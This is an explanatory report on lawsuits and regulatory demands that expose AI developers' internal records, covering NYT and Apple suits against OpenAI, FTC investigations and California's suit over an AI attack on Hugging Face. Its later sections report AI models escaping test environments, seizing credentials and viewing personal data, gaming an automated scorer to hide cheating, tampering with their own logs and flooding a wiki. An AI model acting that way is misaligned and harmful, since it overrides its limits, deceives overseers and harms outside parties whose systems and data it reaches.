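During the lawsuit, OpenAI let the news organizations' lawyers search its training data on machines it controlled. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased some of the lawyers' search results. The Times said it had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a change in settings that the plaintiffs had requested. The episode is weak evidence of concealment, but it shows how much an opponent in court may depend on the developer's equipment and cooperation to find anything in a training set.

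The parties fought hardest over users' chats. The Times wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and in May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had erased. OpenAI called the order a threat to users' privacy. The duty to retain new logs ended that September, but the company still had to produce a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's order that the plaintiffs receive the whole sample.

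In July 2026 the Times and other news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports accusations that OpenAI deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the plaintiffs' content.

If the second accusation is correct, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent long hours on searches that OpenAI could have run for them, and the company could check how much of a publisher's work it held while the publisher was still trying to find out. But "tools" could mean anything from a program that finds exact sentences in one dataset to an index of every article in every training set, which would be much more useful to a plaintiff. OpenAI's offer to search the chat sample had already indicated in 2025 that it could search outputs in some form.

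A sanctions motion is one side's argument, but this one deserves more weight than a complaint written on information and belief, because the plaintiffs had litigated for more than two years and could draw on OpenAI's records and testimony. OpenAI said earlier that it had to respect users' decisions to delete their chats. That may explain some of the missing logs, but it would not explain the alleged hiding of a search tool. It is unclear how OpenAI has answered that accusation or whether the court has ruled on the motion.

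### What Apple can demand from OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI extends to the laptops and private messages of individual engineers. It concerns hardware, since OpenAI is developing a consumer device and has hired more than 400 former Apple employees. According to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), Apple filed the suit on July 10, 2026, against OpenAI, io Products (a device company that had merged with OpenAI), and two of those former employees. One is Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who had spent 24 years at Apple. The other is Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026.

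Apple (2026) said the case arose from an internal investigation that had uncovered "a pattern of theft". Apple started with an advantage over most plaintiffs because some of the evidence was on its own servers and devices. Fortune (2026) quotes a message in which Liu told an Apple colleague, Alyssa Peng, that he could still reach the company's network storage, adding "so funny". Apple alleges that a software bug gave him this access and that he used it to download hardware designs and testing procedures while working at OpenAI. Peng allegedly helped him, and joined OpenAI in April.

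The message is good evidence that Liu knew he had access. Apple's claims about what he downloaded and whether OpenAI benefited are still allegations, though Apple says it has forensic evidence for some of them. The law firm Lowenstein describes a separate claim, which does not depend on Liu's laptop, that an Apple partner was misled into thinking Apple had authorized it to use a proprietary metal-finishing process for OpenAI.

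In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). If more employees were involved, it would be harder to blame one careless engineer, but that alone would not show that managers had asked anyone to take files.

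OpenAI replied publicly that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and that it wished Apple had raised the issues before suing. Yet Apple says in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February. Both statements could be accurate if the letter covered only some of the later accusations, and the text of the letter would probably settle this. OpenAI also published messages between Liu and Apple employees. They may help his defense, but OpenAI chose which messages to publish and didn't have to include unfavorable ones.

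Apple did not want to wait for ordinary discovery. The defendants agreed that it could question its chosen witnesses, but only once each. Apple objected that it would then probably have to wait until the end of discovery to question them, while OpenAI raced to launch its device, according to a filing quoted by 9to5Mac.

On October 13, Judge Edward Davila granted part of Apple's request. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

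| What Apple wanted | Davila's decision |
|---|---|
| Forensic images that the defendants had already collected | Granted |
| Guides, scripts and presentations used to interview Apple staff for OpenAI hardware jobs | Granted |
| Liu's conversations with Peng on the messaging app LINE since January 1, 2026 | Granted |
| Early depositions of Liu, Tan and Peng | Granted |
| Deposition of a fourth person | Refused for now |
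| Testimony on behalf of OpenAI and io Products | Allowed, including on the roles of Liu, Tan and Peng |
| All research and development documents on metal finishes, power management or batteries for consumer devices | Refused on the fast schedule and left to ordinary discovery |
| Requests that used the term "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred until Apple defined the term more precisely |

The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five days for material they had already collected. A forensic image is a complete copy of a device's storage, which can include traces of deleted files and of programs someone ran. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that Davila found Apple's concern about preserving some evidence "well-taken". He was referring to logs and other traces that can disappear as people keep using a device.

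Davila agreed with the defendants that the requests were broad and that complying would be "onerous". He called their complaint that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous". His decision gave Apple quick access to records about particular people and conversations but not, for the time being, to OpenAI's wider hardware research.

Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Such an order would restrain OpenAI until the trial. The defendants then agreed to preserve evidence and not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information. They also agreed to provide, within 14 days, forensic images of employees' devices and accounts that held Apple information, for Apple's expert to inspect. Levytam (2026),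 in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, put the number of employees at 14.

Davila approved the agreement on October 16 and declared the injunction request moot. The Dispute Index notes that he did not decide whether anyone had taken a trade secret. His earlier remark suggests that he found Apple's preliminary case persuasive, but it was a prediction about a temporary order and carries much less weight than a finding. OpenAI's promise is not an admission either, because a company with no use for Apple's files would lose little by agreeing not to use them.

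Later that month the judge ordered OpenAI to provide more details about how it recruits and how its employees use devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Such details could show whether engineers routinely work on personal computers and which software they use, subjects developers publish little about. Most of the material will go only to Apple's side at first. A trial might make more of it public, but not before July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

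### An engineer's AI agent as evidence

Liu's use of AI at work has become part of the evidence. On August 31, Apple described its first analysis of a MacBook that Liu had used after leaving the company and that his lawyers had recently handed over. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit* reports that in March Liu allegedly used a confidential Apple circuit schematic to run a simulation in LTspice, a standard program for testing circuit designs. In messages from about the same time, he said his AI "agent" had learned to run LTspice and review the results.

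Apple argues that giving a trade secret to an AI system that learns from it "may create irreversible and continually propagating uses" of the secret. This argument depends on whether the agent received the schematic and on what "learned" means. Training a model on new data changes the model itself. An engineer can also teach an agent to use a program by writing instructions or saving an example, which leaves the model unchanged and is much easier to undo. Liu's words fit this second meaning at least as well as the first.

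Press reports have blurred this distinction. Gizmodo's *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI* describes an allegation that Liu deployed an agent to run simulations of the schematic. Qureshi (2026), in *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit*, goes further, reporting Apple's claim that he "trained an automated AI agent" to run simulations using Apple's engineering logic. These claims need different proof:

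| Claim | Support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Liu had an AI agent that could run LTspice | His own messages | Contemporaneous message, quoted by his opponent |
| Liu used an Apple trade-secret file in March 2026 | Apple's forensic expert | Expert opinion that the court has not tested |
| The agent worked with that file | The timing of the messages and the simulation | Inference, disputed by the defendants' expert |
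| An OpenAI model permanently absorbed Apple's secrets | Apple's argument about how AI systems learn | Allegation |

The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used a purported trade-secret file with any AI platform, according to Bot Mutiny. That finding covers only what the expert could examine. Apple learned of the simulation because Liu had run it on a Mac mini that later synced with the MacBook, and in August Apple was still asking for access to the Mac mini. The News International's *Apple's new evidence sparks pushback from OpenAI lawyers* (2026) reported that the defendants had also asked the court to throw out two declarations from Apple's experts, arguing that Apple had introduced them too late, in a 126-page reply brief. In his October 13 order, Davila declined to choose between the experts' findings on deleted evidence.

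The public evidence therefore consists of an employee's messages about an AI agent and the experts' readings of traces on his devices. No transcript of the agent's sessions appears to be public, though one could show directly whether Liu gave the agent the schematic, what he asked it to do and whether it saved anything for later. It is also unclear whether the agent ran on an OpenAI product or on a model available only to staff. If it ran on a staff-only model, the case could produce one of the few court records of an internal model in use.

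Apple also says Liu used another tool at OpenAI that had the same name as an internal Apple engineering application. The matching name is a reasonable ground for demanding the software, but it does not establish that the two programs share code, because engineers reuse names.

Apple accuses Liu of trying to destroy evidence, based on messages from June 2026. It said that Liu, after learning of its investigation, sent Peng instructions for destroying evidence and that she agreed to follow them. According to Davila's summary of Apple's account to the court, Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to start using them more. Restoring a device normally erases it, and using it afterward can overwrite what remains. But the defendants say Apple does not argue that either of them deleted or restored anything. Qureshi reports that Apple's recent filings make a stronger claim,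 that the messages prove deliberate destruction.

In its August 31 filing, Apple also accused OpenAI itself of actively destroying evidence (Welch, 2026, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*). In a separate filing the same day, OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". Liu's messages to Peng are evidence about two employees and do not show that OpenAI's managers or lawyers knew of the advice. Liu has filed a declaration, a written statement to the court, about the wiping of devices and his AI experiments, and Apple's lawyers will be able to question him about both at his deposition.

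By December, Apple had raised the number of trade secrets it says OpenAI took from 104 to 481. *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (Dent, 2026) also reports the higher figure. The increase may reflect what Apple found in the forensic images, but Apple may also have divided the same files into smaller units, since a plaintiff chooses how to list its secrets. The number does not measure how much of the material OpenAI used.

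### OpenAI's claims against Apple

In October OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI accused the employee of sending more than a hundred files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple said it could not find any confidential OpenAI information and that OpenAI had filed the accusation without notice.

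OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple on November 27. It alleges that Apple learned about a new device and OpenAI's future hardware plans by rehiring an employee who had worked at OpenAI for six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working with OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reports that OpenAI also claims Apple's employment agreements unlawfully restrict competition, and that Apple rejects the allegations.

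These are allegations, but OpenAI should be able to support part of its case from its own systems. If someone emailed a hundred files to a personal account, OpenAI's logs may record the file names, times and addresses. OpenAI would need Apple's records to show that anyone at Apple opened the files or asked for them, and Apple likewise needs records from OpenAI.

Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) said before the October orders that discovery could force two secretive companies to reveal how they recruit, develop hardware and protect confidential information. The counterclaims mean OpenAI may have to reveal more, because to win them it will have to identify the secrets it says Apple took, and so describe an unreleased product to the court and Apple's lawyers.

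## Federal Trade Commission demands, 2023 to 2026

The FTC can demand a developer's records without suing, and a judge normally gets involved only if the developer refuses to comply. Apple, by contrast, had to sue OpenAI before it could ask for an engineer's messages, and a judge then reviewed each request. The FTC sent a demand to OpenAI in 2023, ordered seven companies in 2025 to answer questions about companion chatbots, and sent much longer demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Outsiders know a fair amount about what the agency asked but have seen almost none of the answers.

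### From resolution to courtroom

Under the FTC Act, the agency's staff can issue a CID only after the commissioners pass a resolution allowing compulsory demands on the subject and a commissioner signs the demand. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a broad resolution that covers products and services using AI, or advertised as using it, for ten years. Staff who want a developer's records may therefore need only a commissioner's signature, without a new vote.

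Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law it might violate. In consumer cases, that law is usually Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. Roughly, a company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that could affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

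Once the FTC has served the demand, the company's lawyers generally have 14 days to meet with the agency's staff. Much of the narrowing of the demand happens in these talks. The lawyers might explain that test results sit in several systems, and the staff might agree to take the final reports first and leave the raw logs for later. The two sides usually don't publish what they agreed, so someone who has read the demand still cannot tell how much the company handed over.

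A company normally has 20 days after being served to petition the FTC to limit or quash the demand, and it may raise only objections it has already discussed with the agency's staff. The petition and the commissioners' ruling are generally public.

If the company still refuses and the FTC goes to court, the agency has to pass a fairly easy test. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the records must be reasonably relevant. The Court added that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. A CID is therefore weak evidence that a company did anything wrong.

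When a CID calls for testimony, staff question the witness, who may bring a lawyer, under oath in a private session called an investigational hearing. The transcript resembles that of a deposition, except that no opposing party is present to test the witness's account.

If an investigation ends without a lawsuit or a settlement, the FTC sometimes publishes a closing letter but often announces nothing. Under its rules, a company may stop preserving records for an investigation after twelve months without written communication from FTC staff.

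Section 6(b) study orders are also compulsory, but the FTC can issue them without suspecting any recipient of wrongdoing. When it publishes its findings, it must leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Its study reports often describe practices at several companies without saying which company does what.

### Who may see the answers

Records that a company produces under a civil investigative demand are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist cannot force the FTC to release them, even after the investigation ends. Other enforcement agencies that receive the records must promise to keep them confidential. However, the FTC may use them in court and cannot withhold them from Congress.

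These limits restrict the agency more than the company. A developer that receives a demand is generally free to publish it, summarize it or post its own answers. Few have a reason to, because the answers could help plaintiffs in other lawsuits. But companies that want to sell shares to the public must warn investors about serious legal risks, and in 2026 that obligation led one to disclose some information about an FTC demand.

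### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

On July 13, 2023, The Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The document remains unusual because outsiders can read the agency's questions rather than someone's description of them.

The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy and data security, or involving "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". The second category covered chatbots that make up damaging statements about real people. The table summarizes the main questions.

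| Subject | What the FTC wanted to know | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where OpenAI got its data and how it chose and checked the sources | Download logs, contracts, filtering rules |
| Refinement and testing | How OpenAI adjusted its models after initial training, including with human feedback, and what it did about false statements | Test results, instructions to human raters |
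| Risk assessment | How OpenAI assessed risk and safety before releasing a new product | Written procedures, completed assessments |
| Release decisions | Who decided whether a model was ready | Approval messages, meeting notes |
| Complaints | What people had reported about false or harmful statements | Support tickets, internal responses |
| Security | What happened in a data leak that OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 | Engineers' incident reports |

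The questions about risk assessment and release decisions are the closest to what injured users and Musk's lawyers later tried to prove. The Raines allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and a record of who approved a launch, and on what evidence, could confirm or refute such a claim. GPT-4o did not exist in July 2023, but a complete answer would have described OpenAI's procedures about ten months before the model's launch, and lawyers could then have checked whether the company followed them.

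In the demand, the FTC asked questions about OpenAI's procedures, which doesn't show that those procedures were poor or that they existed. The FTC could ask who approved releases without knowing whether anyone did. It also asked about the data leak, but the evidence that the leak happened comes from OpenAI, which had already announced that a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats and, in some cases, payment details. On the grades of evidence described earlier, the demand ranks below a complaint, because whoever files a complaint at least asserts that the conduct took place.

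The questions are more useful as a guide to what the FTC considered within its authority. It thought a consumer-protection agency could ask how a developer tests a model and who approves it, as well as what the finished product does. But most of the questions concerned products that OpenAI offered or planned to release. A model that employees used for their own work, with no planned launch, was at most a side issue.

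Altman replied on X the same day. He said he was disappointed that the request had begun with a leak, that OpenAI would work with the FTC, and that the company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after its initial training. The last claim partly answers the question about testing before release. However, a social media post is much weaker evidence than an answer to the FTC, which the company has to give under oath, and the length of the work doesn't show how thorough it was.

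### The dispute over authority

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee that oversees the FTC, objected that the demand exceeded the agency's authority. Congress had not passed a law on AI safety, and the FTC was using a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices to question a developer about how it built its models.

Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, had faced a similar objection at a House hearing on the day of the leak. Representative Dan Bishop pointed out that state law usually deals with defamation. Khan answered that libel was not the focus of the agency's enforcement. She was concerned with whether people suffered substantial injury, for example because a company misused their private information or a chatbot revealed it to strangers.

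Cruz's objection is strongest on reputational harm. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that emotional and other subjective harm would not ordinarily be enough to make a practice unfair. A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can lose a job, which is a more concrete injury, but it is unclear how often this happened. The objection is weak on privacy and data security, where the FTC had brought cases for many years before ChatGPT existed.

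The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Cruz's point would matter a great deal in an FTC lawsuit accusing OpenAI of careless safety decisions, but it matters less to a request for information, because under *Morton Salt* an agency may ask questions before it knows whether it has a case. A court would probably have enforced most of the demand, but OpenAI does not appear to have petitioned against it.

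As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced any charge, settlement or closure in its 2023 probe of OpenAI. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". The OpenAI probe was one of those investigations, but the public does not know what the reviewers decided about it. Any records OpenAI produced are presumably still confidential.

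### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the orders covered six corporate groups. These were study orders under section 6(b), so receiving one does not mean the FTC suspected the company of breaking the law.

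The agency asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they develop and approve characters, and how they enforce age limits. It also asked how they make money from users' attention and what they do with personal information from the chats. These questions were narrower than those in the 2023 demand, covering one kind of product and focusing on children. They were also more specific, since a company asked how it approves characters has to describe a particular decision and not just its general approach to safety.

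The orders overlap with evidence that surfaced elsewhere. Messages filed in New Mexico's lawsuit show that Meta's staff had argued in early 2024 about romantic characters and parental controls. A full account of how Meta approved its companions would have had to cover that argument, so the FTC may have learned about it some weeks before the lawsuit made the messages public. Garcia's settlement did not stop the FTC from asking Character.AI how it tested its characters, and the answers could eventually contribute to a report.

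The FTC does not appear to have published a report on the companion chatbots by early December 2026. Past studies suggest this is not unusual. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders about partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies, and its staff published a report a year later. A study of social media and video streaming took almost four years. The partnership report covered deals such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. It described contract terms and exchanges of technical information, and had little to do with safety testing of models.

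### The 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The New York Post had just reported that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing demands for documents and testimony (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Unusually, the agency made the investigation public two weeks before it sent the main demands.

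CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the investigation began in the summer and concerns the risks that AI may pose to consumers. Walker reports that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also put its start before the incident. The attack therefore seems not to have prompted the investigation, though it may have changed what the staff looked for.

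By October they had much more to look for. Walker cites an earlier Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. OpenAI had also just halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did poorly in safety tests. Consumers never received the model, so the test results might never have come up in an injury suit, but they are an obvious thing to request in an investigation of a developer's safeguards.

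The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents about privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations, but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

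The description of the records therefore comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios. Anthropic later said in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that the FTC wanted material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). This broadly matches the source's account, but neither description shows how the FTC worded its questions. The wording could greatly affect what the companies have to produce. If the agency defined a "security incident" as any attempt by a model to get around a restriction, they might have to produce records of thousands of minor events. A definition limited to attacks on outside systems would cover far fewer events and leave out most of the failed attempts that could warn of a serious incident.

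Stanciuc noted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" and that early reports carried no statement from Anthropic. Most companies would promise to cooperate at this point, and the promise does not rule out months of negotiation over what to produce.

### Executives and outside testers

In mid-October the FTC was still planning to question executives. On October 26 it demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but the spokesperson did not identify them. No account of any testimony appears to have become public.

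Testimony can fill gaps in documents. An incident report may record when an agent reached the internet but not why nobody noticed, or whether a manager had earlier rejected a request for better monitoring. But a chief executive may know little about a particular test. The engineers who ran it would probably be better witnesses, and it is unclear whether the FTC has called any.

The FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations, Curi's unnamed source said in October. The source did not name them, but Capelouto and Gold report that the investigation includes METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR sells no chatbot to consumers, but its files may be useful to the FTC. An outside tester can hold its own results, its correspondence with a developer, and drafts of findings that the developer asked it to change or leave out. FTC staff could compare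 these with what the developer turned over.

A demand to METR might also lead some developers to share less with outside testers, because that access is voluntary and developers may expect a regulator to obtain the correspondence. It is not publicly known whether METR has received a CID. As of October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only AI companies known to have received document demands in the investigation.

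Anthropic suspects that politics plays a part. In its filing, it warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Ferguson had said that AI companies were trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. He also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up. In October, the force ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

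Curi sees the testimony demands as apparent confirmation of Anthropic's warning. The evidence for this is mixed. The FTC named only Anthropic when it confirmed the testimony demands, and it sent them on the day the company pitched its shares to investors. But OpenAI received a document demand of similar length on the same day as Anthropic, and people at other companies also have to testify. A company about to sell shares also has good reason to list every possible threat, so the warning is weak evidence of how officials behave. Even if the FTC's motives were partly political, the records it obtained would be no less genuine, though those motives could affect which companies it questioned and which findings it published.

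### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's filing contains far more about its internal testing than anyone has reported from the FTC's demand. Almazora describes a previously undisclosed episode in which four AI models broke out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems while Anthropic and an outside partner were testing the models' hacking skills. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The environments were supposed to have no internet access, but an error left them connected.

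In one session, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. With a saved password that it came across, the model gained administrator rights over a system belonging to an outside party. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had informed the people and organizations affected. It reported no sign that the models had worked together or tried to avoid human oversight. It later suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training.

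The filing is strong evidence that the breakouts happened, because Anthropic was admitting something that could hurt its share price, and companies that mislead investors in such filings can face lawsuits and penalties. The reassuring parts deserve more caution because Anthropic decided what counted as evading oversight, and outsiders have not seen the transcripts. A model that used a stolen password for hours may only have been pursuing its task, as Anthropic's account suggests, but someone who read the transcripts could check whether it also hid what it was doing.

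The FTC's request for incident records seems broad enough to cover those transcripts. It could also cover messages about how the connection error went unnoticed for so long and who decided to restart or suspend the tests. Kwon and Casper pointed out that officials cannot easily request records of internal systems they have never heard of. The filing partly solves that problem because it identifies specific sessions that FTC staff can ask about.

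### How the 2026 demands reach internal use

The 2023 and 2026 demands differ in more than length, although outsiders have the full text only of the first.

| | July 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic, with more organizations to follow |
| Length | 20 pages | More than 50 pages each |
| Main concerns | Privacy and data security; harm to consumers, including to reputation | Privacy and data protection; product safety and security |
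| Records of internal work | Training data, testing, risk assessment and release decisions | Security incidents and safeguards |
| Testimony | None known | Anthropic executives and people at other companies |
| Source of what the public knows | The leaked demand | An unnamed source, FTC spokespeople and Anthropic's filing |

The page counts are a poor measure of scope, since definitions and instructions can fill much of a CID. The change in subject matters more. In 2023 the FTC asked mainly about a product that millions of people were using and the steps that led to its release. The incidents that prompted the 2026 demands involved unreleased models. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called the probe the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents emerged. Records of those incidents would show how developers run and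 contain models internally, which no private suit has shown in any detail.

The FTC still has to connect such records to consumers, and its request for marketing materials suggests one way. If a developer told customers that it tests its models in secure environments, but its incident reports describe repeated escapes, the agency could argue that the statement was deceptive. Staff would need to show that the claim was misleading when the company made it and that it mattered to customers. That would be hard with a general statement that safety is a priority, and much easier with a specific promise to keep test systems offline.

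The agency could also argue that careless testing is an unfair practice. The injured consumers do not have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court ruled for the FTC against a website that sold people's telephone records, although the victims had never dealt with the site. Someone whose personal data an escaped model viewed is in a somewhat similar position. But Accusearch sold records as a business, whereas Anthropic attributes its breakouts to a mistake. One person's exposure also may not be a substantial injury.

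Both arguments become weaker if an internal model harms only the company that runs it. An agent that deletes its developer's test logs or quietly weakens the company's monitoring might be more alarming than one that reads a stranger's file, but it may not injure a consumer or make any advertisement misleading. The FTC could probably still obtain the records while investigating the company's safeguards, but it would have a harder time bringing a case over them. Without a case, it would have few occasions to make them public.

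## State attorneys general and the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a test that the company had run on its own systems, mainly with a model it never planned to sell. The suit is the clearest case so far of a proceeding aimed directly at a developer's internal use of AI. Earlier plaintiffs reached OpenAI's internal work indirectly, in suits over a founder's donations, a user's death or a copied book. The state had few of OpenAI's records when it sued, and it based much of its complaint on what the company had already published.

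### How the attack became public

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It reduced their safeguards because a model that refuses dangerous requests cannot show the full extent of its abilities. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the events did not affect "OpenAI customer data". That statement is easy to misread because the models accessed data from Hugging Face's customers.

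The public learned about the attack in stages, from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and California's investigation. The table draws on OpenAI's (2026) July 21 announcement, which the company later updated; *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which examined the August reports for Fortune; and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

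| Date in 2026 | Source | What became public | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Intruders had broken into its systems, and it believed they were AI agents | Whose agents they were |
| July 21 | OpenAI, by choice | Its models had done it during an internal test with reduced safeguards | What staff had noticed beforehand |
| July 28 | OpenAI, by choice | One model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release; the models had also used accounts on four other services | How often similar things had happened |
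| August 26 | OpenAI, by choice | Staff had seen warning signs since late May, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests | The prompt that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini noted |
| About September 30 | California's subpoena | The state was demanding records | OpenAI's answers |
| November 16 | California's complaint | OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents over 80 times in testing | What those incidents were |

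Notes by Lex's *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026) records that Hugging Face already suspected AI agents when it reported the intrusion. Hugging Face could not tell who was running them. Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial* says OpenAI's statement five days later identified the source. OpenAI says it did not know the source either until July 20. It had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking whether the intruders had reached its data.

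OpenAI's account grew longer over the summer. Fortune (2026) observed that in late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request.

The analysis by METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's account of why its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had written in July that they did it to obtain the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had earned the answers honestly. OpenAI's July account was a reasonable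 early guess, but it left out the agents' attempt to cover up cheating.

METR and Redwood also told Fortune that the agents put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions. This could matter in court, because a log an agent could edit is weaker evidence than one stored out of its reach. It is not publicly clear which of OpenAI's records the agents changed.

Forlini found two main gaps in OpenAI's technical report. The company left out the prompt it gave the agents, which could show whether researchers told them to stay within any limits. It also included no code and none of the agents' messages to each other, although it quoted several of those messages in a blog post dated the same day. For the outside analysis, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to cover only July 7 to 13, so their work does not check its account of the warnings in May and June.

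In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. The company could therefore largely decide what to report and when.

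The first reports under the framework came on September 17 and described six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October.

### From a joint letter to a subpoena

State attorneys general began questioning OpenAI in August, when a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa called on the company to explain the attack. City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the request as a call for greater transparency. OpenAI could have answered it with little more than it had already published.

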